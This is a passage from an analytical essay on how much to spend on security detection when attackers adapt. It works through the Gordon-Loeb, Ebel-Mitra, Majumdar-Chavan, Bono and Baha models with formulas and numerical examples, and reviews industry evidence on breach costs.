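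Warnings alone may have temporarily deterred attacks in one case. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that ran from December 2017 to June 2018 and cost a few thousand pounds. It showed adverts to people searching for DDoS-for-hire services, telling them that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS‐attacks*, a later comparison across several European countries, found mixed results and no clear short-term reduction.

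Arrests don't always discourage a suspect's associates. In September 2026, Dutch police arrested a previously convicted hacker on suspicion of helping the extortion group ShinyHunters. The group's remaining members sharply escalated their attacks within days, according to Krebs on Security's *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026), though one case isn't enough to tell whether the arrest provoked the escalation.

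Attackers who are deterred from one target may also choose another. According to a summary of the treaty study by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017), enforcement pushed some attacks towards countries that had not signed. A firm gains just as much when an attacker moves on as when the attacker gives up, so a detector can be worth its price to a firm even if it doesn't reduce the total number of attacks.

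## How much to spend when the attacker responds

A defender who buys a detector must also decide how much to spend on it. More money can pay for more labelled examples, more analysts or a second layer, but each addition usually helps less than the one before. Economists have a well-known rule that a firm facing attackers who don't respond should spend at most about 37% of what it expects to lose. That rule can fail badly when attackers can try harder or give up in response.

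### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that protects one set of information, such as a customer list. A breach costs the firm L, which already allows for the chance that nobody attacks. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending z lowers that probability to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to minimise its total cost:

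$$S(z,v)\,L + z$$

Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar makes a breach less likely, that each dollar helps less than the last, and that no finite sum makes the information perfectly safe. They also assume that the firm cannot change how often attackers try. Under these assumptions, the firm should keep spending until one more dollar lowers the expected loss by one dollar.

To get further, they needed a specific form for S, and they chose two families:

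$$S_1 = \frac{v}{(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}}, \qquad S_2 = v^{\,\alpha z+1}$$

Higher values of α and β mean that money buys more protection. Suppose a breach costs 1,000,000 dollars, an attack is certain, and spending z dollars leaves a breach probability of 0.5 / (1 + z/10,000). This belongs to the first family, with β equal to 1. Setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to one dollar gives

$$\frac{50}{(1+z/10{,}000)^2} = 1, \qquad z = 10{,}000\,(\sqrt{50}-1) \approx 60{,}700$$

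The firm's optimal spending is about $60,700, or 12% of the $500,000 it would otherwise expect to lose. This lowers the breach probability from 50% to 7.1% and brings the total cost, including the remaining expected loss, to about $131,400. If the firm treated 37% of the expected loss as a target and spent $184,000, its total cost would be about $209,700. When β is 1, optimal spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

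In the second family, the most vulnerable system is not always the best place to spend, because highly exposed information becomes very expensive to protect. Gordon and Loeb's example is the news that a firm wants to sell one of its businesses, which so many people could leak that watching them all would cost too much. With a loss of $400,000 and α at 0.00001, spending pays only if the initial breach probability is between about 12% and 70%. Below that range there is too little to gain, and above it a dollar buys too little protection.

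### Where 37% comes from and when it fails

The exact ceiling on spending is 1/e of the expected loss, or about 36.8%. Gordon and Loeb proved it for their two families of breach functions and left open whether it held more generally. The mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended it to many others, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*. Their main condition is that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

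With that condition, the proof is short. At the optimum, the last dollar removes one dollar of the remaining expected loss. Call that remaining loss E, so the last dollar removes a share 1/E. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so z dollars together must have cut the expected loss by a factor of at least e^(z/E). The original expected loss was therefore at least E·e^(z/E). Writing u for z/E,

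$$\frac{\text{spending}}{\text{original expected loss}} \le u\,e^{-u} \le \frac{1}{e}$$

because u·e^(−u) is largest when u is 1.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that the ceiling can fail when later dollars remove larger shares. In his main example, a sum b buys complete security, and spending less than b leaves a breach probability of

$$S = v\left(1-\frac{z}{b}\right)^{k}$$

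When k is just above 2, the best spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss. A small change to the tail of this function makes it satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions. Dropping a technical condition on smoothness allows lower values of k, which raise the maximum to 79% when k is 1.1 and toward 100% as k approaches 1. When k is close to 1, each dollar buys nearly the same amount of protection until protection is complete, so a firm that spends at all should buy almost complete protection.

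Detectors can easily break the condition. When a detector deters attacks only above a critical detection rate, as in the previous section, the spending that takes it past that rate prevents far more loss than the spending before it. Detectors also have fixed costs, such as collecting the first labelled attacks. Gordon and Loeb leave these out, but note that a fixed cost is added to the best spending as long as the whole purchase is still worthwhile. In the example, a fixed cost of $50,000 would raise the total from 12% to 22% of the expected loss.

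Willemson's more basic objection is that nobody has shown that either family describes a real system. To use the model, a firm has to estimate its own breach function, and Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to estimate even the starting probabilities.

### Attackers who can try again or give up

*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) keeps the Gordon-Loeb breach functions and adds an attacker who chooses how many times to try. An earlier version of the work, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022), traces the idea to a model of weapons deployment from about 1951 by the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute.

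The game is a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. The defender's spending sets the probability s that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker sees s, makes y independent attempts at a cost of c each, and gains G if at least one succeeds. The attacker therefore chooses y to maximise

$$G\left[1-(1-s)^{y}\right] - c\,y$$

Attacking stops being worthwhile when s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when an attempt costs little compared with the prize. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to lower s to this level the price of deterrence.

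In their example, a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1. If the defender spends z, each attempt's chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.75/(1 + z). The figures below follow from their formulas, which allow fractions of an attempt.

| Defender's spending | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's total cost |
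|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.28 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.61 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 2.2 | 25% | 7.51 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.88 |

A defender who assumed one attempt, as Gordon and Loeb do, would spend 1.74 and expect a total cost of 4.48. But the attacker would respond by trying about twice as often, raising the defender's cost to 8.61. The defender does best by spending 6.88, which is enough to deter the attacker. That is 74% of the 9.28 the defender would lose by doing nothing, or twice the maximum under the 37% rule.

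This attacker makes more attempts when the defender spends a little on detection. The number of attempts peaks at 3.7, when the defender spends 2.15, and falls to zero as spending rises further. Ebel and Mitra compare this to an arms race that one side eventually can't afford.

Their general result is that the defender always does one of three things, which they label "all in", "some" and "none". All in means paying the price of deterrence. Some means reducing the risk while attacks continue, and none means spending nothing extra. Which is best depends on how vulnerable the system is at the start and on the ratio

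$$R = \frac{L/d}{G/c}$$

where d is the cost of a unit of defence. When R is high enough, the defender should always deter. That happens when a breach hurts the defender much more than it helps the attacker, when defence is cheap, or when attempts are expensive.

The best budget can also change abruptly. In one of their examples, both sides have 100,000 dollars at stake, an attempt costs 10,000 dollars, and the breach function comes from the second family. By their formulas, a defender whose initial breach probability is just under 80% should spend about 94,000 dollars to deter the attacker. Slightly above 80%, deterrence costs more than the loss it prevents, so the defender should spend nothing. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, the defender should spend about 26,000 dollars in both cases.

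These results look bad for defenders when automation makes attempts cheap. If an attempt in the first example cost 0.1 instead of 1, deterring the attacker would cost 74 instead of 6.88, far more than the 10 at stake. Partial protection wouldn't help, because the attacker could offset it with more attempts. The defender would do best to spend nothing and accept a 99% chance of a breach.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. An unchanged detector gives the same answer whenever it receives the same file, so repeated attempts help an attacker only if they differ. The model also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences beyond its cost, whereas a real failure can expose the attacker's method. Both points make deterrence easier than it is in the model. Ebel and Mitra's defender also can spend money only on making attacks less likely to succeed,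 and can do nothing once one has succeeded.

### Discovery before an attack and repair after it

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let the defender pay for repair as well. Their model is about AI systems, such as an assistant that a malicious document can hijack, but it can also describe a detector if the weakness is an evasion method that neither side has found yet.

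The defender first chooses two rates. Testing finds and closes the weakness at rate m, and once an attacker is in, the defender ends the compromise at rate μ, so a compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker sees both rates and chooses a search effort a, which costs c per unit, paid in advance. Searching finds the weakness at rate ra, where r is the productivity of the search. Since both sides search with constant rates, the attacker gets there first with probability ra/(ra + m). The attacker then gains v per unit of time until the repair (v was the initial breach probability in the earlier models). The attacker's expected profit is

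$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - c\,a$$

One more unit of effort raises the first term by vrm/(μ(ra + m)²) and costs c. Setting the two equal gives the attacker's best response:

$$a^* = \frac{1}{r}\left(\sqrt{\frac{vrm}{c\mu}} - m\right)$$

or zero if this is negative. The first unit of effort brings in vr/(mμ), and later units bring in less, so the attacker doesn't search at all if

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}$$

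Only the product of the two rates matters for deterrence. A defender who finds weaknesses slowly can make up for it by ending attacks quickly, because an attacker who expects to be thrown out soon has less reason to search. Below the threshold, the probability of a compromise is

$$p = 1-\sqrt{\frac{m\mu c}{vr}}$$

Majumdar and Chavan illustrate the model with v = 4 and with r, c and the starting rates of discovery and repair all equal to 1. The defender loses 8 for each unit of time that a compromise lasts. The attacker succeeds half the time, and the defender's expected loss is 4. Doubling either rate lowers the chance of a compromise to 29%. But doubling discovery lowers the expected loss to 2.34, while doubling repair lowers it to 1.17, because the remaining compromises also last half as long.

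### Three answers when repair is fixed

Suppose first that the defender can't change the repair rate. Raising the discovery rate by one unit costs κ. Let m₀ be the starting discovery rate, M = vr/(cμ) the rate that would deter the attacker, and A = L/μ the expected loss from one compromise, where L is now the loss per unit of time. If m₀ is below M, the defender's best discovery rate is

$$m^* = \begin{cases} m_0 & \text{if } \kappa \ge \dfrac{A}{2\sqrt{Mm_0}} \\[2ex] \dfrac{A^2}{4\kappa^2 M} & \text{if } \dfrac{A}{2M} < \kappa < \dfrac{A}{2\sqrt{Mm_0}} \\[2ex] M & \text{if } \kappa \le \dfrac{A}{2M} \end{cases}$$

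With the illustrative numbers, this works out as follows.

| Cost of a unit of discovery | Best policy | Discovery rate | Chance of a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | No added spending | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5, as an example between 1 and 2 | Added spending, but attacks continue | 1.78 | 33% |
| 1 or less | Full deterrence | 4 | 0% |

The policies resemble Ebel and Mitra's three, but here the budget changes smoothly as the cost of discovery changes. Majumdar and Chavan also show that full deterrence is worth buying when

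$$\kappa \le \frac{Lc}{2vr}$$

If the attacker's search cost c halves, the highest discovery cost at which deterrence is worthwhile also halves. A defender who can afford to deter attackers today may therefore have to tolerate attacks once AI makes searching for evasions cheaper.

### Why repair matters more when attacks are cheap

Majumdar and Chavan then let the defender spend on both discovery, at 0.6 per unit, and repair, at 1.2 per unit. When they cut the attacker's search cost from 1 to 0.125, the two kinds of spending gave very different results. The first column below applies their formulas to a defender who spends nothing extra.

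| | No added spending | Can fund only discovery | Can fund both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Repair rate | 1 | 1 | 2.40 |
| Chance of a compromise | 82% | 79% | 73% |
| Expected time compromised | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Total cost to the defender | 6.59 | 6.57 | 4.10 |

Being able to fund repair as well as discovery cuts the total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, while the best spending on discovery alone saves only 0.02. All of the extra money goes to repair, even though each unit costs twice as much as a unit of discovery. Most of the benefit comes from shorter compromises. Attackers still have a 73% chance of success, so the repair budget would look like a poor investment if judged only by how often they get in.

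The reason is visible in the formulas for what one more unit of each rate is worth:

$$\frac{\text{benefit of faster repair}}{\text{benefit of faster discovery}} = \frac{m}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1+p}{1-p}$$

If the discovery and repair rates are equal, a unit of repair is worth three units of discovery when half of attackers succeed, and about ten when 82% succeed. An attacker who can search with little effort will usually succeed whatever the defender does, but faster repair reduces the damage from each success.

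At higher search costs, the defender does best to fund both discovery and repair. At a search cost of 0.25, the chance of a compromise is 58% whether or not the defender can fund repair, but funding it cuts the expected time compromised from 0.58 to 0.25. At 0.6, deterrence becomes worthwhile and costs 2.58 with both kinds of spending, compared with 3.40 with discovery alone. From 4 upwards, the starting rates are enough to deter the attacker.

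Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative and did not fit them to attack data, so a real organisation's saving could be quite different.

The advantage of repair also depends on damage building up steadily. A bank usually can't undo a fraudulent transfer by discovering it a week later, and a thief who has copied a customer list keeps the copy. Suppose a compromise in the example cost the defender 4 immediately and 4 per unit of time, instead of 8 per unit of time, while the attacker's gain stayed the same. Raising the repair rate to 2.40 would then produce a net saving of about 0.8 instead of 2.5. If all the damage and the attacker's gain came immediately, faster repair would be worth nothing.

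### What this means for a detection budget

A detector can contribute to the rate of discovery or the rate of repair. A detector that scans files or messages on arrival can keep an attacker out, and testing it for new evasions is discovery in Majumdar and Chavan's sense. A detector that watches for intruders already inside a network speeds up repair, because the length of a compromise includes the time before anyone notices it. So the choice is often between two kinds of detection, or between a detector and the staff who act on its alarms.

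A simple example without game theory shows how evasion changes that choice. Suppose an organisation faces 100 attempted intrusions a year, and each successful one does 2,000 dollars of damage a day for 30 days. The organisation can either raise the share it blocks on arrival by five percentage points or cut intruders' average stay from 30 days to 20.

| Share blocked on arrival | Saving from blocking five points more | Saving from a ten-day shorter stay |
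|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300,000 dollars | 200,000 dollars |
| 40% | 300,000 dollars | 1,200,000 dollars |

Evasion lets in six times as many intruders, so shortening their stay becomes six times as valuable, while the value of blocking five more intrusions doesn't change. Blocking those five may also become harder as attackers adapt, and some spending on detection can even increase the attacker's return from evasion. Intruders can also evade monitoring inside the network, although in the malware experiments, disguising behaviour was harder than disguising a file.

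Discovery is still worth funding when one repair blocks many attacks. Majumdar and Chavan analyse testing that picks one possible attack at random in each round. With 1,000 attacks and a separate repair for each, fixing them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a whole family, the average falls to about 29 rounds. Both figures assume that later updates don't undo earlier repairs, but retraining a detector can easily undo them.

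Even perfect testing may never finish if attackers keep gaining new options. Majumdar and Chavan prove that under suitable conditions a defender eventually covers each particular attack, even if the set of possible attacks grows without limit. But at any given moment some attack may still not be covered, and a persistent attacker needs only one. This is another reason to keep some of the budget for dealing with attacks that succeed.

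### Evidence on what security spending returns

To apply any of these models, a defender needs to know how much risk another dollar removes. The most widely available figures come from companies that sell security products. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at 4.99 million dollars. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's account of the same research, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security operations had costs about 1.93 million dollars lower than those that didn't use them, and they identified and contained breaches about 65 days sooner. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the mean time to identify and contain a breach across all the organisations was 247 days, six days longer than the year before.

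These figures are consistent with shorter attacks costing less, but they are weak evidence that the tools caused the saving. Organisations that use AI extensively probably also have larger security teams and better backups, which would lower their costs anyway. IBM also sells such tools, so it has an interest in reporting a saving.

The research also can't show whether the tools prevent breaches, because all 602 organisations it covered had suffered one, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). It could even understate the tools' value. If good detectors stop small breaches and miss only the most sophisticated ones, their users will appear in the sample only when they have had unusually bad breaches.

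Even taken at face value, a saving of 1.93 million dollars per breach doesn't justify spending that much. A firm with a 5% chance of such a breach each year would save an average of 96,500 dollars a year, before paying for the tools. The tools would save more if they also prevented breaches or attempts, but the survey doesn't measure that.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that compared organisations' security measures with their security outcomes. Reducing the attack surface, for example by closing unneeded network connections, was consistently the most effective measure, followed by installing security updates quickly. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems in this way were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next most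 effective measure. Reducing the attack surface and updating quickly both close weaknesses before anyone exploits them, so in Majumdar and Chavan's terms they raise the discovery rate. These findings don't contradict the case for repair, because most of the studies counted incidents, and a faster response mainly makes incidents shorter.

Such comparisons can be misleading. In the review, 69% of organisations that required a second proof of identity at login paid a ransom after an attack, compared with 81% of those that did not require it. A login check does not help a company recover its files, so careful organisations probably both require the check and prepare for recovery. The same measure prevented 99% of account takeovers in a study of Microsoft accounts, but it was the least effective of the 11 measures in Marsh's data on whole organisations. According to the review, some organisations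 may have applied it inconsistently or faced more capable attackers.

Evidence on detection is especially hard to collect. Many of the studies used scans of organisations' networks from outside, which usually can't show whether anyone is monitoring activity inside. Questionnaires can cover monitoring, but they rely on organisations to describe themselves accurately. The results also show whether a security measure was present or how good it was, not how much was spent on it, so they can't provide the breach function that Gordon and Loeb's formula needs.

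A firm can get some of the missing numbers by hiring testers to attack it and recording how often they get in and how long they stay. Repeating the exercise after a purchase would show which of these the purchase changed. The testers have to try to evade detection, or the results will apply only to attackers who don't adapt. But since testers get paid whether or not they succeed, the exercise can't show how many real attackers would have given up.

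## When spending on detection makes evasion more profitable

The attacker in Ebel and Mitra's model can respond to a better defence with more attempts, but can't make the defence itself less effective, as evasion does. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker who can invest in reducing the effectiveness of whatever the defender has bought. The adversarial discount is the share of a defence's effectiveness per unit that this investment destroys. Bono writes about AI tools on both sides, but the mathematics doesn't depend on AI.

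### Stronger attacks and weaker defences

The defender invests d, the attacker invests a, and an attack succeeds with probability

$$q = \frac{X}{X+Y}, \qquad X = h(a)\,q_0, \qquad Y = (1-q_0)\,\bigl(1+s\,d\,\delta(a)\bigr)$$

X is the attacker's strength in the contest, Y is the defender's, and q₀ is the breach probability before either side invests. The function h(a) starts at 1 and rises with the attacker's investment, with diminishing returns. It covers anything that strengthens attacks regardless of the defence, such as finding software flaws faster. The function δ(a) is the effectiveness of each unit of defence. It falls as the attacker invests in evasion, by less with each further unit. The factor s measures how much useful information is available to the defence. It matters when a defender protects several attack surfaces, but on a single surface it only multiplies d, so the examples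 below set it to 1.

Economists use formulas of this kind, called contest functions, for rivalries such as lobbying, lawsuits and wars, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain. This one is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\cdot\frac{h(a)}{1+\delta(a)\,d\,s}$$

The attacker's strength multiplies the odds of a breach, and the surviving defence divides them.

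Suppose the breach probability starts at 20% (odds of one to four). When the attacker invests a, let h(a) = 1 + a/(a + 2) be the relative strength of attacks and δ(a) = 1/(1 + a) be the share of its effectiveness that each unit of defence keeps. If the attacker invests nothing, a defender who invests 3 divides the odds by four and cuts the breach probability to 5.9%. If the attacker then invests 2, attacks become 1.5 times as strong, and each unit of defence keeps only a third of its effectiveness, an adversarial discount of two thirds. The three units of defence now divide the odds by two instead of four.

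| Effect of the attacker's investment | Change in the odds | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.9% |
| Stronger attacks only | × 1.5 | 8.6% |
| Erosion only | × 2 | 11.1% |
| Both | × 3 | 15.8% |

The defence still helps, because the same attacker would succeed 27.3% of the time against a defender who had invested nothing. Against that defender, though, all of the attacker's gain would come from stronger attacks, because there would be no detection to evade.

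Defenders can try to preempt erosion by attacking their own systems and fixing the weaknesses they find. Bono expects this to shrink the discount but not remove it, because an attacker can use a new weakness at once, while a defender must first develop a fix that doesn't break anything else.

### The arms race ratio

To compare the two sides, Bono divides the effect of a little more attacker investment by the effect of a little more defence. Write Φ for X + Y, the denominator of the breach formula. Differentiating gives

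$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial a} = \frac{q_0(1-q_0)\,[\,h'(1+\delta ds) + h\,|\delta'|\,ds\,]}{\Phi^2}, \qquad -\frac{\partial q}{\partial d} = \frac{q_0(1-q_0)\,h\,\delta s}{\Phi^2}$$

Most of this cancels in the division, which leaves the arms race ratio:

$$R = \frac{h'(1+\delta ds)}{h\,\delta s} + \frac{|\delta'|\,d}{\delta}$$

The first term is the attacker's return from stronger attacks. The second, which Bono calls the erosion premium, is the return from weakening the defence. It is zero when the defender has invested nothing and grows in proportion to d.

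In the example, R is 0.5 before either side invests. A small investment in attack then raises the breach probability by 8 percentage points per unit, while one in defence lowers it by 16. Once the defender has invested 3 and the attacker 2, the first term is still 0.5 but the erosion premium has reached 1, so R is 1.5. Further investment in attack now raises the breach probability by 3.3 points per unit, while further investment in defence lowers it by only 2.2.

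R compares the effects of units of effort, not dollars, so the advantage does not necessarily pass to the attacker at R = 1. Suppose a unit of attack costs 30,000 dollars and a unit of defence costs 10,000. If R is 1.5, a dollar spent on attack has half the effect of a dollar spent on defence. Measuring the attacker's effort in units twice as large would double R without any real change in attack or defence.

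### Why attackers invest more at first and then less

Suppose a breach is worth 100 to the attacker and each unit of investment costs 1. The next table applies Bono's formula with the same functions as before.

| Defender's investment | Attacker's best response | Breach probability | Breach probability if the attacker invested nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 28.6% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 26.6% | 11.1% |
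| 3 | 6.4 | 23.9% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 8.1 | 17.6% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 7.3 | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 5.2 | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Two effects produce the rise and fall. With more defence, each unit of evasion undoes more protection, which raises the attacker's return roughly in proportion to d. But that return is also divided by Φ², which grows with the square of d. Once the defence is strong enough, it stops nearly all attacks even when badly eroded, so further evasion barely changes the outcome.

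In this example, the rise in the attacker's investment comes entirely from erosion. Strengthening attacks brings the greatest return when the breach probability is near 50%. Here that probability never exceeds a third, so an attacker who could only strengthen attacks would invest less from the first unit of defence onward. Investment can also rise and then fall without erosion, as it does in Ebel and Mitra's model and in Majumdar and Chavan's, where the attacker cannot weaken a defence that is already working. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker's search effort peaks when the defender's rate of discovery is a quarter of the rate that would deter the attacker.

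Bono also uses erosion to explain how attackers came to adopt AI. If new tools have a fixed cost, attackers may keep their old methods until defenders have built something worth eroding. In the example, investing gains the attacker only 5.6 when there is no defence, so a fixed cost of 8 would rule it out. With just 0.3 units of defence, the gain passes 8 and the attacker adopts the tools. Bono describes only this threshold, but there is a second at about 9 units of defence, above which the gain drops below 8 again. Bono considers this an account of past adoption, since the fixed cost of AI tools is now close to zero.

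### Why a less effective defence can deserve more money

The defender loses V in a breach and pays c_d for each unit of defence. The best response is to keep investing until one more unit saves exactly what it costs, which gives

$$d^*(a) = \frac{\sqrt{V q_0(1-q_0)\,h\,\delta s/c_d}\; - q_0 h - (1-q_0)}{(1-q_0)\,\delta s}$$

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose a breach costs the defender 100 and a unit of defence costs 1. If the attacker invests nothing, the defender should buy 3.75 units, which lowers the breach probability to 5%. If the attacker invests 2, the defender should buy 6.48, even though each unit adds only a third as much protection.

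This happens because erosion also damages the units the defender already has. With 3.75 units in place, erosion helps raise the breach probability from 5% to 14.3%, which leaves more risk to remove. Another small purchase now lowers that probability by 1.8 percentage points per unit, up from 1 before.

An attacker's investment does not always increase the defender's best purchase. If a breach costs only 20, the best purchase falls from 0.99 units against an attacker who invests nothing to 0.62 against one who invests 2. A defender with so little protection has little for the attacker to undo, so erosion mainly makes new units a worse buy. Bono's claim that a strategic attacker increases the best level of investment compared with the Gordon-Loeb model, which has no such attacker, is therefore true only at the higher stakes.

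### Where the contest settles

The next table shows the Nash equilibrium when a breach is worth 100 to the attacker and costs the defender 100, with and without erosion.

| | Attacker can only strengthen attacks | Attacker can also erode the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's investment | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Defender's investment | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Breach probability | 5.7% | 19.8% |
| Defender's total cost | 10.1 | 27.0 |
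| Arms race ratio | 1 | 1 |

With erosion, both sides spend heavily and the breach probability ends up almost exactly where it started, at 20%. The defender would still lose more by stopping, because with no defence the attacker would invest 3.0 and the defender would lose 28.6. The defence is therefore worth about 1.7, compared with 11.25 against an attacker who didn't respond.

A defender who ignored the attacker's response would buy 3.75 units and expect a total cost of 8.75. The true cost would be 26.8, about three times the forecast. The choice itself would add little to that cost, since a defender who could commit first and fully anticipated the attacker's response would buy about 5 units and still face a total cost of 26.7.

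The arms race ratio is the same in both columns, and this is no accident. If B is the attacker's gain from a breach and c_a the cost of a unit of attack, the attacker invests until B × ∂q/∂a equals c_a. The defender does the same with V and c_d. Dividing one condition by the other gives

$$R = \frac{c_a V}{c_d B}$$

Whenever both sides invest, only costs and stakes determine the equilibrium ratio. Bono describes contests with steep erosion as settling at a high R, but the harm from erosion appears in the spending and the breach probability, not in R.

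### When there is only one equilibrium

Bono's uniqueness result says that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided √(h/δ) is strictly concave, meaning that its growth keeps slowing. Two conditions together guarantee this. Attacks must gain strength at a diminishing rate, and erosion must satisfy

$$\delta\,\delta'' \ge 2(\delta')^2$$

This is the same as requiring that 1/δ never rise at an increasing rate. In the example, 1/δ = 1 + a, which rises at a constant rate and so only just meets the condition.

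Exponential erosion, such as δ = e^(−a), fails the test. Each further unit of evasion removes a constant share of the remaining effectiveness, whereas that share shrinks under the example's erosion function. Suppose 100 is at stake and the defender always responds optimally. As the attacker's investment goes from 0 to 2 to 3, the arms race ratio in the original example falls from 6.1 to 3.0 to 2.3, so it can match any given ratio of costs and stakes only once. With exponential erosion, it rises from 6.1 to 7.6 and then falls to 1.2, so it can match the same ratio twice. Bono notes that such a model can have several equilibria and leaves it out.

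Bono's proof has a gap. It inserts the defender's best response into the attacker's payoff and then finds the attacker's best choice. That describes an attacker who moves first and anticipates the defender's reaction, not one who takes the defence as given. With 100 at stake on each side, an attacker who moves first invests 12.3 instead of 7.8. The conclusion still holds when erosion has the form 1/(1 + βa), where β sets its steepness. As the attacker invests more and the defender responds, the attacker's gain from a further unit always falls, so it can equal the unit's cost only once.

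Bono's second result is that the contest converges to equilibrium from any starting point if each side gradually moves its investment toward its current best response, there is exactly one equilibrium, and best responses stay within limits. They do stay within limits, because neither side gains by spending more than the whole stake. The rest of the proof rules out endless loops by showing that any region of starting points shrinks in area as the contest proceeds, whereas the region inside a closed loop would keep the same area. A defender who starts late therefore reaches the same equilibrium as one who starts early, but suffers more breaches on the way. If the two sides adjust in steps, the steps must be small enough not to overshoot. In Bono's simulations, closing 15% of the gap each round was safe.

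Neither result guarantees that an equilibrium exists. If the functions in the example stay the same but a breach costs the defender 10,000 and earns the attacker 130, the defender should buy about 49 units against an inactive attacker. That much defence makes evasion attractive, and the attacker's best response is to invest about 4. The defender should then raise the defence to about 137 units, at which point the attacker does best to stop, and the defender can go back to 49. As in the inspection game, no pair of fixed choices is stable. This happens because the attacker's best response drops abruptly to zero, whereas Bono's argument assumes that it changes smoothly.

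### Arms races that continue

The idea that enforcement encourages concealment is older than AI. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006) studied criminals who try harder to avoid detection as public spending on catching them rises. When they do, harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests and more crimes.

*Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) models erosion as all or nothing. The attacker can pay for a hiding technology that makes attacks undetectable, and the defender can pay for a new detection technology that exposes them again, so attacks are detectable only if the defender invested last. The defender can't see whether the attacker is hiding, but grows more suspicious the longer it detects nothing, and eventually invests.

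In one version, an attack of size x earns the attacker 2√x, minus an expected penalty of mPx if it is detectable, where m is the intensity of monitoring and P is the fine. Suppose mP is 1 and no attack can be larger than 4. A detectable attacker chooses a size of 1 and earns 1, while a hidden one chooses 4 and earns 4, so hiding is worth 3 per period. If the fine doubles, a detectable attacker cuts the attack to 0.25 and earns 0.5, and hiding becomes worth 3.5. If this persuades a previously detectable attacker to start hiding, the doubled fine would increase the average attack size if the attacker were hidden more than a fifth of the time.

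Baha finds three possible outcomes, depending on the costs and gains of hiding: neither side invests, both keep investing in cycles, or the attacker stays hidden for good. Raising penalties can start an arms race where neither side was investing, and past a certain level, raising them further makes attacks larger on average. Combining more monitoring with lower fines works better. The attacker faces the same expected penalty, but the defender learns sooner when detection has stopped working and can respond sooner, which discourages hiding. Baha cites tax research by Bustos and colleagues and customs research by Yang, in which closer monitoring pushed people toward methods the authorities could not detect.

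Bono's equilibrium has no such cycles because both sides choose a level of effort and each can see what the other has done. Baha's account seems to better describe an attacker who finds a new evasion method that works until the defender discovers it, while Bono's fits steady pressure from many attackers who each try many small variations.

Erosion also changes who attacks. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models telecoms networks in which an attacker's payoff rises with the square of the yield from the routes into the network. Suppose the payoff is that square minus fixed costs of 10. A defence that cuts the yield from 6 to 2 turns a profit of 26 into a loss of 6, so ordinary attackers leave. A capable attacker, however, might develop a new route with a yield of 8 at an extra cost of 40. The new route would have added only 28 to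 the payoff before the defence but adds 60 afterwards, so it becomes worth developing. This assumes that the defence doesn't affect the new route, which is the worst case for the defender.

### Estimating the erosion function

All of Bono's results depend on the shapes of h and δ, which the paper assumes rather than estimates. The contest function is also a choice. Jia and colleagues describe alternatives in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio. Suppose that each unit of defence halves the odds of a breach. The first unit then lowers the breach probability from 20% to 11.1%, as in the example, but three units lower it to 3.0% instead of 5.9%, and ten lower it to 0.02% instead of 2.2%. A defender who could observe only the effect of the first unit could not tell which formula to use for the budget.

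Effort has no natural unit either. Bono treats a and d as abstract intensities and does not specify how much intensity a given budget buys. The prices charged by services that sell evasion could help measure the attacker's effort, though they do not include the buyer's own time.

A single δ also has to cover very different kinds of evasion. Bono himself says that attackers get around good detection by disguising attacks, and around good triage (sorting alarms by urgency) by flooding the defender with alarms. Those attacks may not weaken every defence equally. If the attacker's current methods destroy 90% of a file scanner's effectiveness and 20% of a behavioural monitor's, the defender mainly needs to know which of the two to buy, and an average of the two figures would hide that.

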